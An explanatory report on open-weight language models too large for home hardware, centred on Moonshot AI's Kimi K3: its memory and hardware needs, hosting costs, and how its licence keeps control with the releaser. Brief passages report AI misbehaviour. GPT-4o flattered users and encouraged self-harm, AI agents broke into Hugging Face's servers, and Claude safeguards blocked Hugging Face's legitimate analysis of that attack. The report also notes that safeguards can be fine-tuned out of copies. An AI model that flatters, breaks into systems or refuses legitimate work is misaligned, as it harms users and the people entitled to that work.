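# Open-weight AI models too large for consumer hardware, and who controls their use

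## What does publishing a model's weights hand over?

Kimi K3 is a large language model, an AI system that produces text and program code on request, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and made the whole model free for anyone to download on 26 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records both dates and lists K3 as the largest such release up to then. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that the files take up 1.56 terabytes. An ordinary home computer has far too little memory to run them, so almost everyone who uses K3 does so through a company that runs it in a data centre.

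Publishing the weights therefore makes the model available to everyone in principle, though relatively few people can use it. The contents of the files determine what those people can do with the model and what Moonshot can no longer do.

### Weights and the machines that run them

Publishing a model's weights hands over mostly numbers. Weights, also called parameters, are the values that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers, and together they determine how it responds. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. To use the finished model, somebody has to load the weights into memory and run a program that calculates with them, a process engineers call inference.

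The program first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these through the model's layers, where the weights transform them step by step. The last step yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A one-page answer takes hundreds of these rounds. K3 has 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

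K3 uses only some of its weights for each token. In all but one of its layers, the weights are divided into 896 blocks, known as experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token, alongside two that always run. That makes 104 billion active parameters per token, under 4% of the total. The remaining weights must still be available, because the next token may need different experts. Developers of such "mixture-of-experts" models therefore state two sizes: the total, which largely determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number, which largely determines how much calculation each token requires.

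The two main ways to change how a finished model responds are system prompts and fine-tuning. A system prompt is a standing instruction, such as "answer only questions about our products", that whoever runs the model puts before the user's message. It doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning does, by continuing the training on new examples, and it produces a derivative, which is a changed copy of the original. Quantization also produces a derivative, by storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which sometimes makes the model behave worse.

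Publishing a model's weights hands over only some of its safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and such model-level safeguards are part of the weights. Filters, monitoring and account checks are service-level safeguards, which are part of the computer system around the model, so downloading the weights does not install them.

### Five parties to one model

Moonshot developed K3 and published its weights, which makes it the model's releaser. It put the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. A hub is a site that stores models for others to download, and ModelScope is another. A host is a company that runs a model on its own or rented hardware and sells access to it. Customers usually connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to a model on someone else's machines and get the answer back. By 27 July, Willison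 had counted seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output.

Moonshot therefore both released K3 and hosts it, competing with companies that had no part in making the model. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, serves K3 with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model, and applies its own terms to the trial service. Each host runs a separate service with its own settings, filters and terms, even where all of them started from the same files.

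Customers who use a model through a host may well be experts. For *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) put questions from Japanese accounting, tax and banking exams to twelve models, nine of them open-weight. They work at Sakana AI, an AI company, but ran none of the nine on their own machines. They used OpenRouter to send questions to Moonshot's service for K3, just as they used it to reach Claude Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic does not publish.

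A self-hoster runs the weights on hardware they own or rent. For K3, this means something like the Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips that Dell's model catalogue lists as compatible. Most self-hosters of a model this size are well-funded organisations.

### Open weights and open source

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, while the developer of a closed model, such as Claude, keeps them and lets people use the model only through services the developer runs or authorises. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term is stricter.

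The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. Under version 1.0, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition requires a full description of the data and a list of where to get any data that is available. The Open Source Initiative's explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, goes somewhat further and counts all legally shareable training data among the components. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, list Pythia and OLMo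 among the models that comply, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among those that do not.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that most frontier models described as open source come without the training pipeline or the datasets. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot released K3's weights along with a technical report, code for fast calculation and for communication between the model's experts, and tools for running AI agents. The K3 licence lists "training code" among the things it covers, but a licence can cover code that nobody has released, and the list does not include training data.

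The label still causes confusion. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both open-weight and open source. Kimi K3's licence alone makes it fail the Open Source Initiative's test, because large hosts must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot does not claim that K3 is open source, and Willison gives the company credit for writing "open weight" throughout.

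The missing training data limit outsiders' control over K3 only partly. Without them, outsiders cannot retrain K3 from the beginning or check what it learned from, but they can still run, copy and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and needs only new examples.

### What the releaser cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page, but every existing copy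 would have kept working.

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes large open-weight models. Z.ai has a commercial reason to play the problem down, so its agreement is some evidence that the problem is real.

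A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to fix the model for all users at once, as a company running a closed model can. A corrected version helps only those who choose to switch to it. To limit malicious use, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3. On the company's own test of hard cybersecurity problems, the published model solved 81%, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The restriction does not affect the copies of K3 that people have been downloading since July.

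The releaser also cannot see what happens to those copies. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who cannot observe a deployment cannot detect a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. Anyone with the hardware may also alter the model. Moonshot AI expressly grants people the right to fine-tune K3 and pass on the result, and their changes can include removing its safeguards.

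"Irreversible" needs qualifying for a model of K3's size. Casper and colleagues themselves note that ending service can make a model much less accessible, even though copies survive. If every host dropped K3, the files would remain on many disks, but most customers would have no way to use them.

### Four kinds of control

The word "control" covers several things here, and different parties can hold them. It helps to separate four powers.

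The power to set behaviour is the power to decide how a model responds by default. Moonshot used this power when it chose what K3.1 Pro would learn about cybersecurity. A host uses it when it writes a system prompt or turns on a filter for its own service.

A developer can change a model's behaviour after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Publishing the weights gives the same power to people who run the model themselves and to hosting services, which can replace the model they serve with a derivative.

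The company or person running the machines that host a model is the one who can see what people ask and what the model answers. Anthropic found accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system its models run on. Moonshot can monitor traffic on its own K3 service, and NVIDIA can monitor traffic on NVIDIA's, but people who host K3 themselves don't have to show either company how they use it.

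The power to stop use includes refusing a request, closing an account and withdrawing a model. It can also block legitimate use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, safeguards on Claude models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, because the analysis resembled an attack. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for help.

With a closed model, one developer can hold all four powers. Moonshot was briefly in that position with K3.1 Pro. It began selling access through its own API on 23 October 2026 and released the weights about twelve days later. TechNode reported the release on 5 November (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Before the release, Moonshot could have altered or withdrawn the model for every customer. Afterwards, its powers to change, observe and stop covered only its own service, apart from whatever its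 licence lets it enforce. Anyone able to run the files gained the same powers over their own copy.

### How the models outgrew the home

How many people can run an open-weight model depends on its size. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper whom you take home and use as you please. The comparison works for models small enough to run on a home computer, but the largest ones have been too big for that for some time.

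In July 2022 the research collaboration BigScience published BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has almost four times as many parameters in total but uses far fewer at once. Six months later Moonshot released Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, and Willison wondered in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) whether it was the largest open-weight model ever. DeepSeek's model card for the preview of V4 Pro lists 1.6 trillion, though the research firm SemiAnalysis notes that the card for the later full release lists 1.7 trillion. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is smaller, at one trillion (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

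| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |
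| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | Stanciuc |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Metro Libre |

In the eighteen months from R1 to K3, the total number of parameters roughly quadrupled and the number of active parameters nearly tripled. Developers still publish smaller models too. DeepSeek, for example, released V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, alongside V4 Pro. Larger models are not always better. On the Japanese finance exams of Sugiura and colleagues, Mistral Large 4 scored 58% and came tenth of the twelve models, behind the smaller-class models Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But the two best open-weight models on that test were K3.1 Pro, at 83%, and K3, at 80%, and the next one scored seven points below K3. One set of exams is thin evidence for a general rule, but it does show why a customer might prefer a model that only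 a data centre can run.

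## What hardware does a trillion-parameter model need?

A computer running K3 has to hold the model's weights in memory and reread many of them for every token it produces. The amount of memory determines whether the model will run, and memory speed limits how quickly it can answer. A few published numbers are enough to work out both limits.

### How much memory the weights take

The formula for the memory is:

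memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes (TB). Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, which reduces the total to 1.4 TB, the figure Digital Trends gave when the weights came out.

The published package is somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation), measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB) in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The difference has two causes. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the format divides the weights into groups of 32 and gives each group an 8-bit scale, a number that multiplies every value in the group. This adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Moonshot AI also left part of the model at 16 bits. Its configuration file applies the 4-bit format only to the experts that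 the model selects among, and excludes the two experts that always run and the attention components, which relate each token to earlier ones.

The dimensions in that file account for nearly all of the model's size. The selectable experts have about 2.72 trillion weights, which take up 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits each. The other 57 billion or so are only 2% of the weights, but they add 115 GB because they are stored at 16 bits each.

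No single consumer machine comes close to holding K3's 1,561 GB. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end gaming graphics card, has 32 GB of memory, so K3 would need 49 of them. The desktop computers in AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) have an unusually large 128 GB each, and K3 would need 13 of those.

Even some data-centre servers have too little GPU memory for Kimi K3. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. One with eight of the newer B200s has 1,536 GB, which a small hosting company found was 25 GB too little, according to umans.ai's *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026). Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which is enough.

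The B300 server's spare memory soon fills up because the program running the model also stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, says K3 "can barely fit" in one such server and sets the minimum at eight B300s, eight of AMD's MI355X chips or sixteen B200s. When umans.ai first ran K3 on sixteen B200s, the system could safely handle only two AI agents at a time. With four or eight agents, the space for intermediate results filled up and work stopped. The company later made room for roughly 150 long sessions by dividing the model differently across the same chips.

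Older GPUs can run Moonshot AI's K3, but it takes more of them. SGLang, a rival to vLLM, lists two servers with eight H200s each, or four with eight H100s each. Hyperstack used 32 H100s. Each GPU had to take an equal slice of every layer, so the GPU count had to divide evenly into both K3's 96 attention heads (parallel units within the attention components) and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token. Sixteen GPUs would have met that condition, but each would have had to hold 98 GB of weights, more than an H100's 80 GB, and the next count that works is 32.

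These are minimums. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more accelerators, a term that covers GPUs and similar chips.

### Why every expert must stay within reach

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 104 billion parameters for each token. Which parameters it uses can change from one token to the next, so it is difficult to keep only those in memory and leave the rest on a disk.

In each of K3's 92 mixture-of-experts layers, a router takes the list of numbers that represents the current token and calculates a score for each of the 896 experts. The program selects the 16 experts with the highest scores. It shortens the token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, to reduce the computation the experts require, and passes the shorter list through those 16. It adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher, and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. It then adds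 the output of two other experts that always run. The next layer has its own router and 896 different experts.

One token therefore passes through 1,472 of the model's 82,432 selectable experts. The program cannot predict all the experts a token will use, because each router's scores depend on what the earlier layers produced. So all the experts have to be stored where the program can fetch them quickly. The speed depends on whether they are in a GPU's memory, in the computer's main memory or on a disk.

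### How fast a machine can answer

For a single user, reading the weights usually takes longer than calculating with them. That gives a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. If all of K3's weights were stored at 4 bits, each token would require reading 104 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 52 GB. An ordinary desktop's main memory delivers around 100 GB per second, which allows at most about two tokens per second. A fast solid-state drive (SSD) delivers around 10 GB per second, which allows about one token every five seconds. Keeping recently used experts in memory, called caching, can speed up generation from an SSD because the next token may need the same experts.

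The published model is even slower because Moonshot left part of it at 16 bits. For each token, the chips read about 26 GB of selected experts and 111 GB of everything else, or 137 GB in all. At 100 GB per second, that allows only 0.7 tokens per second. People who run K3 at home therefore have good reason to compress the 16-bit part too.

Data-centre GPUs avoid the problem by reading in parallel. When each GPU holds a slice of every layer, they all read at once and their bandwidths add up. vLLM produced 111 tokens per second for one user on eight NVIDIA GB300s. Each token requires reading 137 GB, so the GPUs together read about 15 TB per second, about 150 times the desktop's rate.

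The vLLM developers then raised the speed to 331 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The chips may therefore produce several tokens each time they read the large model's weights.

### Why a host pays less per token

A host can make a similar saving by batching, which means processing many customers' requests together. The chips read a weight once and use it for every request in the batch that needs it.

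How much this saves depends on how often the requests share experts. As a rough model, suppose that each token selects its 16 experts at random. A batch of *n* tokens then needs, on average, 896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ) different experts in each layer. Adding the part of the model that every token uses gives the following amounts for K3 as published:

| Tokens processed together | Different experts needed per layer | Data read in total | Data read per token |
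|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 16 | 224 | 473 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1,101 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,543 GB | 6 GB |

With 16 requests, few share an expert, and nearly all the saving comes from reading the common part once. With 256 requests, the chips read almost the whole model, but each expert processes between four and five tokens on average. The table assumes that routers select experts at random, which real routers don't do. It also shows only the saving in reading weights, although calculation and intermediate results take time too with large batches.

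A user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s posted the results on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The hardware produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 146.9 for 54 simultaneous requests, almost nine times as many. The typical wait for a 512-token answer rose from 28 seconds to a minute.

Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or $2 per GPU. This was a "spot" price, a discount for machines that the company can take back when it needs them. H100s belong to the same generation as H200s. If the 32 H100s ran at the speeds the H200 user measured, a lone user would pay about $1,060 per million tokens. With 54 requests running all the time, the cost would fall to about $121, which is still about eight times the $15 that Moonshot charges.

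Newer chips can make K3 profitable to host if customers keep the server busy. In a test with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, umans.ai got 552 output tokens per second from a server with eight B300s handling 16 requests at a time. At Moonshot's prices for input and output, that work would bring in about $79 an hour, or nearly $10 per GPU, so a host can make money if B300s rent for well under that. According to umans.ai, a B300 rents for about 1.4 times as much as a B200 and produces three times as many tokens. Large organisations might have enough work to keep such a server busy, but one person reading one answer at a time does not.

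Renting Hyperstack's 32 GPUs continuously for a year would cost about $560,000 at the spot price. Estimates for buying hardware are much less reliable. One commenter on Hugging Face guessed that a company would need to spend around $1 million to serve K3. Another user, in a discussion titled *cpu + ram, no gpu*, claimed that a used server with 3 TB of ordinary memory and no GPUs could cost about $10,000. Neither figure is a seller's quote. They differ so much largely because the first is for a machine that can serve paying customers, while the second is for a user who doesn't mind slow responses.

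### Running very large models at home

Hobbyists and chip makers have nevertheless run trillion-parameter models on much cheaper equipment. Most of these demonstrations used Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with 32 billion of its trillion parameters active. The full model takes up about 600 GB, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5*. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, cut it to 240 GB by storing each weight in about 1.8 bits on average.

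AMD connected four desktops with 128 GB of memory each and ran a version of K2.5 compressed to 375 GB. The cluster produced between 8 and 9.5 tokens per second. AMD describes the setup in full, but it has an interest in the result because it makes the processors. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, and a token has to pass through them in order, so with one user, usually only one machine is working at a time. The cluster can therefore use the memory capacity of all four machines, but it doesn't combine their memory bandwidth as the GPUs in a data-centre server do.

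A Reddit user called APFrisco ran Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using Intel Optane, a discontinued kind of memory module that is slower than ordinary memory but much faster than an SSD. The workstation had 768 GB of second-hand Optane, 192 GB of ordinary memory as a cache and a graphics card with just 12 GB, according to Digital Citizen's *Used Optane memory helps run a 1 trillion parameter AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* quotes the original post, which reports about four tokens per second. This is the builder's own figure, as *Discontinued Optane Local LLM Powers a Kimi K2.5 Desktop Run* notes, and no manufacturer has confirmed it.

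Other experimenters leave most of the experts on an SSD. The program keeps in memory the parts that every token needs and reads the other experts from the SSD as they are selected. Willison (2026) collected several such reports. The programmer Dan Woods first ran a 397-billion-parameter model in 48 GB of memory. A user called seikixtc then ran K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB, and Daniel Isaac reached about 1.7 tokens per second on an Apple M4 Max machine with 128 GB. Experimenters have even run K3 this way on a 64 GB MacBook Pro, at about one token every three seconds.

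The best speed reported for K3 on home equipment is about four tokens per second. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a user's report of running a 2-bit version with 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090s. The figure is rough because the account is second-hand and the standard speed test crashed.

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Time for 2,000 tokens | Reported by |
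|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, four AMD desktops | 8.3 (after a long prompt) | 4 minutes | AMD |
| K2.5, workstation with Optane | about 4 | 8 minutes | APFrisco, quoted by Tom's Hardware |
| K2.5, M4 Max machine with SSD | about 1.7 | 20 minutes | Isaac, quoted by Willison |
| K3 at 2 bits, 768 GB of memory and two graphics cards | about 4 | 8 minutes | a user, summarised by 0dev |
| K3 as published, eight GB300s | 111 | 18 seconds | vLLM |

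Two thousand tokens is a modest amount for these models. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it generates that text at the same speed as the answer.

Long prompts add to the wait. A computer can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so computing power matters more than bandwidth at this stage, and home machines have far less computing power than data-centre GPUs. AMD's cluster took 40 seconds to begin answering a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and four minutes for one of about 16,000. The home K3 machine processed prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second. At that rate, the 8,192-token input in umans.ai's test would take two to three minutes, and an agent working through a large codebase may need to process far more tokens.

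A large model run on a home machine is "local" in the sense that it gives its owner privacy and independence. The owner's prompts stay on the owner's machines, and no host can read them or close the account. AMD also says that this keeps data under the user's control. But for most purposes a home machine is too slow to replace a host's service. Conversation is slow, and work with long documents or agents is slower. Jobs that can run overnight suit these machines better, but in eight hours a machine producing four tokens per second writes only about 115,000 tokens. Moonshot would charge $1.73 for that much output from K3.

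Compressed models may not behave quite like the originals. Running a model "locally" also doesn't always mean running it on home hardware. In *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, Unsloth reported that its 1-bit version of K3 "ran locally" at 36 tokens per second on four B200s, which are data-center GPUs.

### What moves the boundary

Better compression lets home machines run larger models. Willison (2025) reported that in July 2025 a developer needed two Macs with 512 GB of memory each to run the original Kimi K2 at 4 bits. K2.5 is about the same size as K2, but Unsloth's smallest version of it fits on a machine with 256 GB, where the company expects it to produce about ten tokens per second.

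Meanwhile, new models have been getting larger. Unsloth has compressed Moonshot AI's K3 to 861 GB at about 2 bits per weight and 594 GB at about 1 bit. It reports "top-1 accuracy", roughly how often the model's first choice of token is the right one, of about 90% and 79% respectively. The smallest version in AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* is about 540 GB, which is more than the 512 GB that AtomicChat treats as the limit for well-equipped machines. K3 also has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.5, so with the same number of bits per weight, it would run at about a third of the speed on a machine with enough memory for either.

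The price of memory matters most to people who run a model alone. Each extra dollar per gigabyte adds about $1,560 to the cost of a machine that holds all of K3, and $240 to one that holds the smallest version of K2.5. A host pays the increase too, but spreads it over every customer who uses the server. Buyers can avoid high prices with second-hand Optane, but only while old stock lasts. Streaming experts from an SSD replaces most of the memory with cheaper storage, but the user waits longer for a response.

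## What does the releaser still control after publication?

Moonshot cannot recall the copies of K3 that people have downloaded, but its licence sets out what others may do with the files and what they owe in return. Moonshot also chose when to publish the model and was its only source until then. A licence like K3's would have little practical effect on a model that people run at home. It matters more for K3 because the companies able to sell access to a model of that size are few, visible and mostly large.

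### From MIT to the Kimi K3 License

Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, under the MIT License in June 2026, according to Çelebi (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the same licence. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the work, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A host that sells access to GLM-5.2 therefore owes Z.ai no payment and doesn't have to tell the company.

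Moonshot started from nearly the same terms. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT License with one added condition, which Willison quotes. Anyone who uses the model in a very large commercial product must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" in the product's interface. This gives Moonshot free advertising, but the condition requires nothing else.

With K3, Moonshot stopped calling the licence "modified MIT". It kept the display rule and added a much more demanding condition for large hosts.

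| Condition | MIT License (GLM-5.2) | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the copyright and licence notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Display the model's name | No | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same, with exemptions |
| Reach an agreement with the releaser | No | No | Companies with a hosting business and over $20 million in yearly revenue, before any commercial use, with exemptions |
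| Avoid listed uses | No | No | No, but use must be legal |

### The Kimi K3 License, clause by clause

The K3 licence has five clauses. Under the first, anyone who passes on the model must include the notices, and every user must obey the law.

The second concerns "Model as a Service", which Moonshot AI defines as giving third parties access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Selling API access is the usual example. The definition excludes products that use a model only within specific features, and companies that only relay requests to someone else's service. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or any derivative for "any commercial purpose" if it or any of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business and the combined revenue of the company and its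 affiliates exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

The clause's $20 million threshold applies to a corporate group's total revenue, so a chip maker with a small hosting business would easily exceed it. The business that triggers the clause can offer any language model. Read literally, the clause would therefore require a cloud company that hosts only other developers' models to get Moonshot's agreement before putting K3 in its own product.

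The third clause is the display rule, which requires showing the name "Kimi K3". Its revenue threshold is $20 million a month ($240 million a year), counting only revenue from the product or service that uses the model. A typical host would therefore need an agreement long before it had to display the name.

The fourth clause exempts two kinds of use from both requirements. One is internal use, which must not make the model, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities" available to third parties. This exemption is narrow because it restricts sharing outputs as well as the model. A large cloud company could use K3 to look for faults in its own accounts system, but not to write software that it sells, because its customers would receive K3's output.

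The other exemption is for anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners". The licence doesn't define that term, name any partners or explain how a host becomes one, so Moonshot presumably decides. The owner of an app with 200 million users would have to show K3's name if it ran the weights itself or bought access from an uncertified host, but not if it bought access from a certified one. Moonshot can therefore give large customers a reason to choose the hosts that have reached terms with it.

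In the fifth clause, Moonshot disclaims all warranties and liability, for what the model produces as well as for the files.

K3's public licence mainly protects Moonshot's income and name. These clauses require users to obey the law but don't otherwise forbid particular uses. Other developers do forbid some uses. Google's licence for its Gemma models, which *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines, restricts sexually explicit content, among other things. K3's licence also gives Moonshot no right to inspect anyone's system, require an update or cancel the permission of a user who has kept to the conditions. A small host may change how K3 behaves without telling Moonshot.

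### Five cases

A university lab that runs K3 for research needs no agreement. The second clause restricts only commercial use by organisations with a Model as a Service business, so it doesn't cover the lab's research, even though many universities take in far more than $20 million a year. The lab may also fine-tune K3 and publish the result with the required notices. It could need an agreement if the university sold outside companies access to language models and the lab used K3 in paid work for them.

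A small host that earns $5 million a year and belongs to no larger group may sell access to K3 at any price and keep all the money. It would need an agreement once its revenue over twelve months passed $20 million, even if most of that came from other models. If a large cloud company bought the host, the buyer's revenue would presumably count toward the threshold, and the host would need an agreement at once.

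The large cloud company itself needs an agreement before it sells access to K3. It also needs one to build K3 into its own commercial software, because the clause depends on what businesses the company runs. Without an agreement, it can still use the weights internally, or use K3 through Moonshot or a certified partner.

An accounting program that uses K3 only to summarise invoices embeds the model in one feature. The company that makes it needs no agreement, whatever its revenue, unless the company or an affiliate also runs a hosting business. The company would have to display "Kimi K3" once the program had over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The rule counts the whole product's users and revenue, so a popular program could reach the threshold even if few people used the K3 feature. General chat apps are harder to classify because their users have a good deal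 of control over the inputs, and the licence doesn't define when a model is "solely embedded" in a feature.

A gateway such as OpenRouter needs no agreement as long as it only relays requests, though the hosts behind it may need one. If the gateway began to run K3 on its own servers, it would become a host, and this exclusion would no longer cover that part of its business. The exclusion is sizeable. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* cites data suggesting that US businesses using gateways account for 30–46% of the tokens that enterprises process with Chinese open-weight models.

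All five answers rest on the wording of the licence, and Moonshot or a court might read the unclear parts differently.

### Why size gives the licence force

K3 needs a data-centre server, and companies that own many of these tend to have revenue from other business. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. If K3 ran on a laptop, thousands of small firms could sell access to it, most of them well below the threshold, and Moonshot would have no practical way to find out who they were.

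A server with eight B300s would bring in about $690,000 over a year of constant use at $79 an hour, the rate estimated from umans.ai's test. Twenty-nine such servers would take a host past $20 million. A company with eight servers, the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends, would earn about $5.5 million and could stay outside the rule if it had no other large source of revenue. A small independent host is therefore possible, but it cannot grow much before it has to deal with Moonshot.

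Hosts also have to advertise, so Moonshot can find them. They have customers and reputations to lose, which makes them more likely to respect a licence than an anonymous downloader.

The largest cloud companies are behaving as if the condition matters. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3 (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their platforms. The talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing. But all three could have downloaded the weights for free on release day, and they have more than enough hardware to run them. The same sources say Moonshot has already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced a revenue-sharing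 agreement with Moonshot in July.

A separate agreement can give Moonshot powers that the public licence does not. Reuters lists data access and the auditing of token usage among the unresolved issues in the talks. Moonshot has to know how many tokens each host sells to collect a share of revenue, so an audit would show it at least how much the model is used on other companies' machines. Data access could show it more, depending on what the parties mean by the term. An agreement could also require a host to filter certain requests or replace an old version of the model, although none of the issues Reuters describes concerns safety. A contract also gives Moonshot a firmer legal basis than the licence alone, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. However, a government can block such agreements by forbidding companies to do business with Moonshot.

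Other releasers want similar arrangements. Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows fine-tuning and commercial use, but anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Alibaba is also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model, according to Reuters' sources. Such terms appeal to Moonshot, according to Interconnected, because training such a model is expensive and earlier licences let other hosts keep everything they earned from it. Yet Moonshot needs those hosts because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone itself. It had to stop accepting new customers for a time after K3's launch.

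### What the launch price can and cannot show

Most of the seven hosts that Willison found on 27 July matched Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. A revenue share might help explain this. If a host pays Moonshot 30%, it keeps $10.50 of every $15. With a model under the MIT License, a host with the same costs could charge $10.50 and make the same profit. The share therefore makes it harder for hosts to undercut Moonshot, which doesn't have to pay it.

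The identical prices are weak evidence that this is what happened. Willison's count comes from the first day, when a host that knew little about its costs or demand might have copied the developer's price. Demand was also high enough that Moonshot had turned customers away, so hosts had little reason to offer a discount. The terms of the agreements are private, and it isn't known how many of the seven hosts were paying Moonshot anything.

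Comparing K3 with an MIT-licensed model such as GLM-5.2 would not settle the matter either, because the two also differ in size. Hosts of GLM-5.2 owe Z.ai nothing, so competition should push each host's price down towards its own costs, making prices vary more. But GLM-5.2 is about a quarter of K3's size, so more companies can run it, on a wider range of hardware, and that alone could produce a wider spread. Isolating the licence's effect would require two models with different licences but similar size, age and popularity, and several months of prices for each.

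### Use restrictions get lost in derivatives

Some developers try to control what people use their models for by listing forbidden uses in the licence. They usually require anyone who publishes a derivative to pass the restrictions on. Google, for example, requires anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

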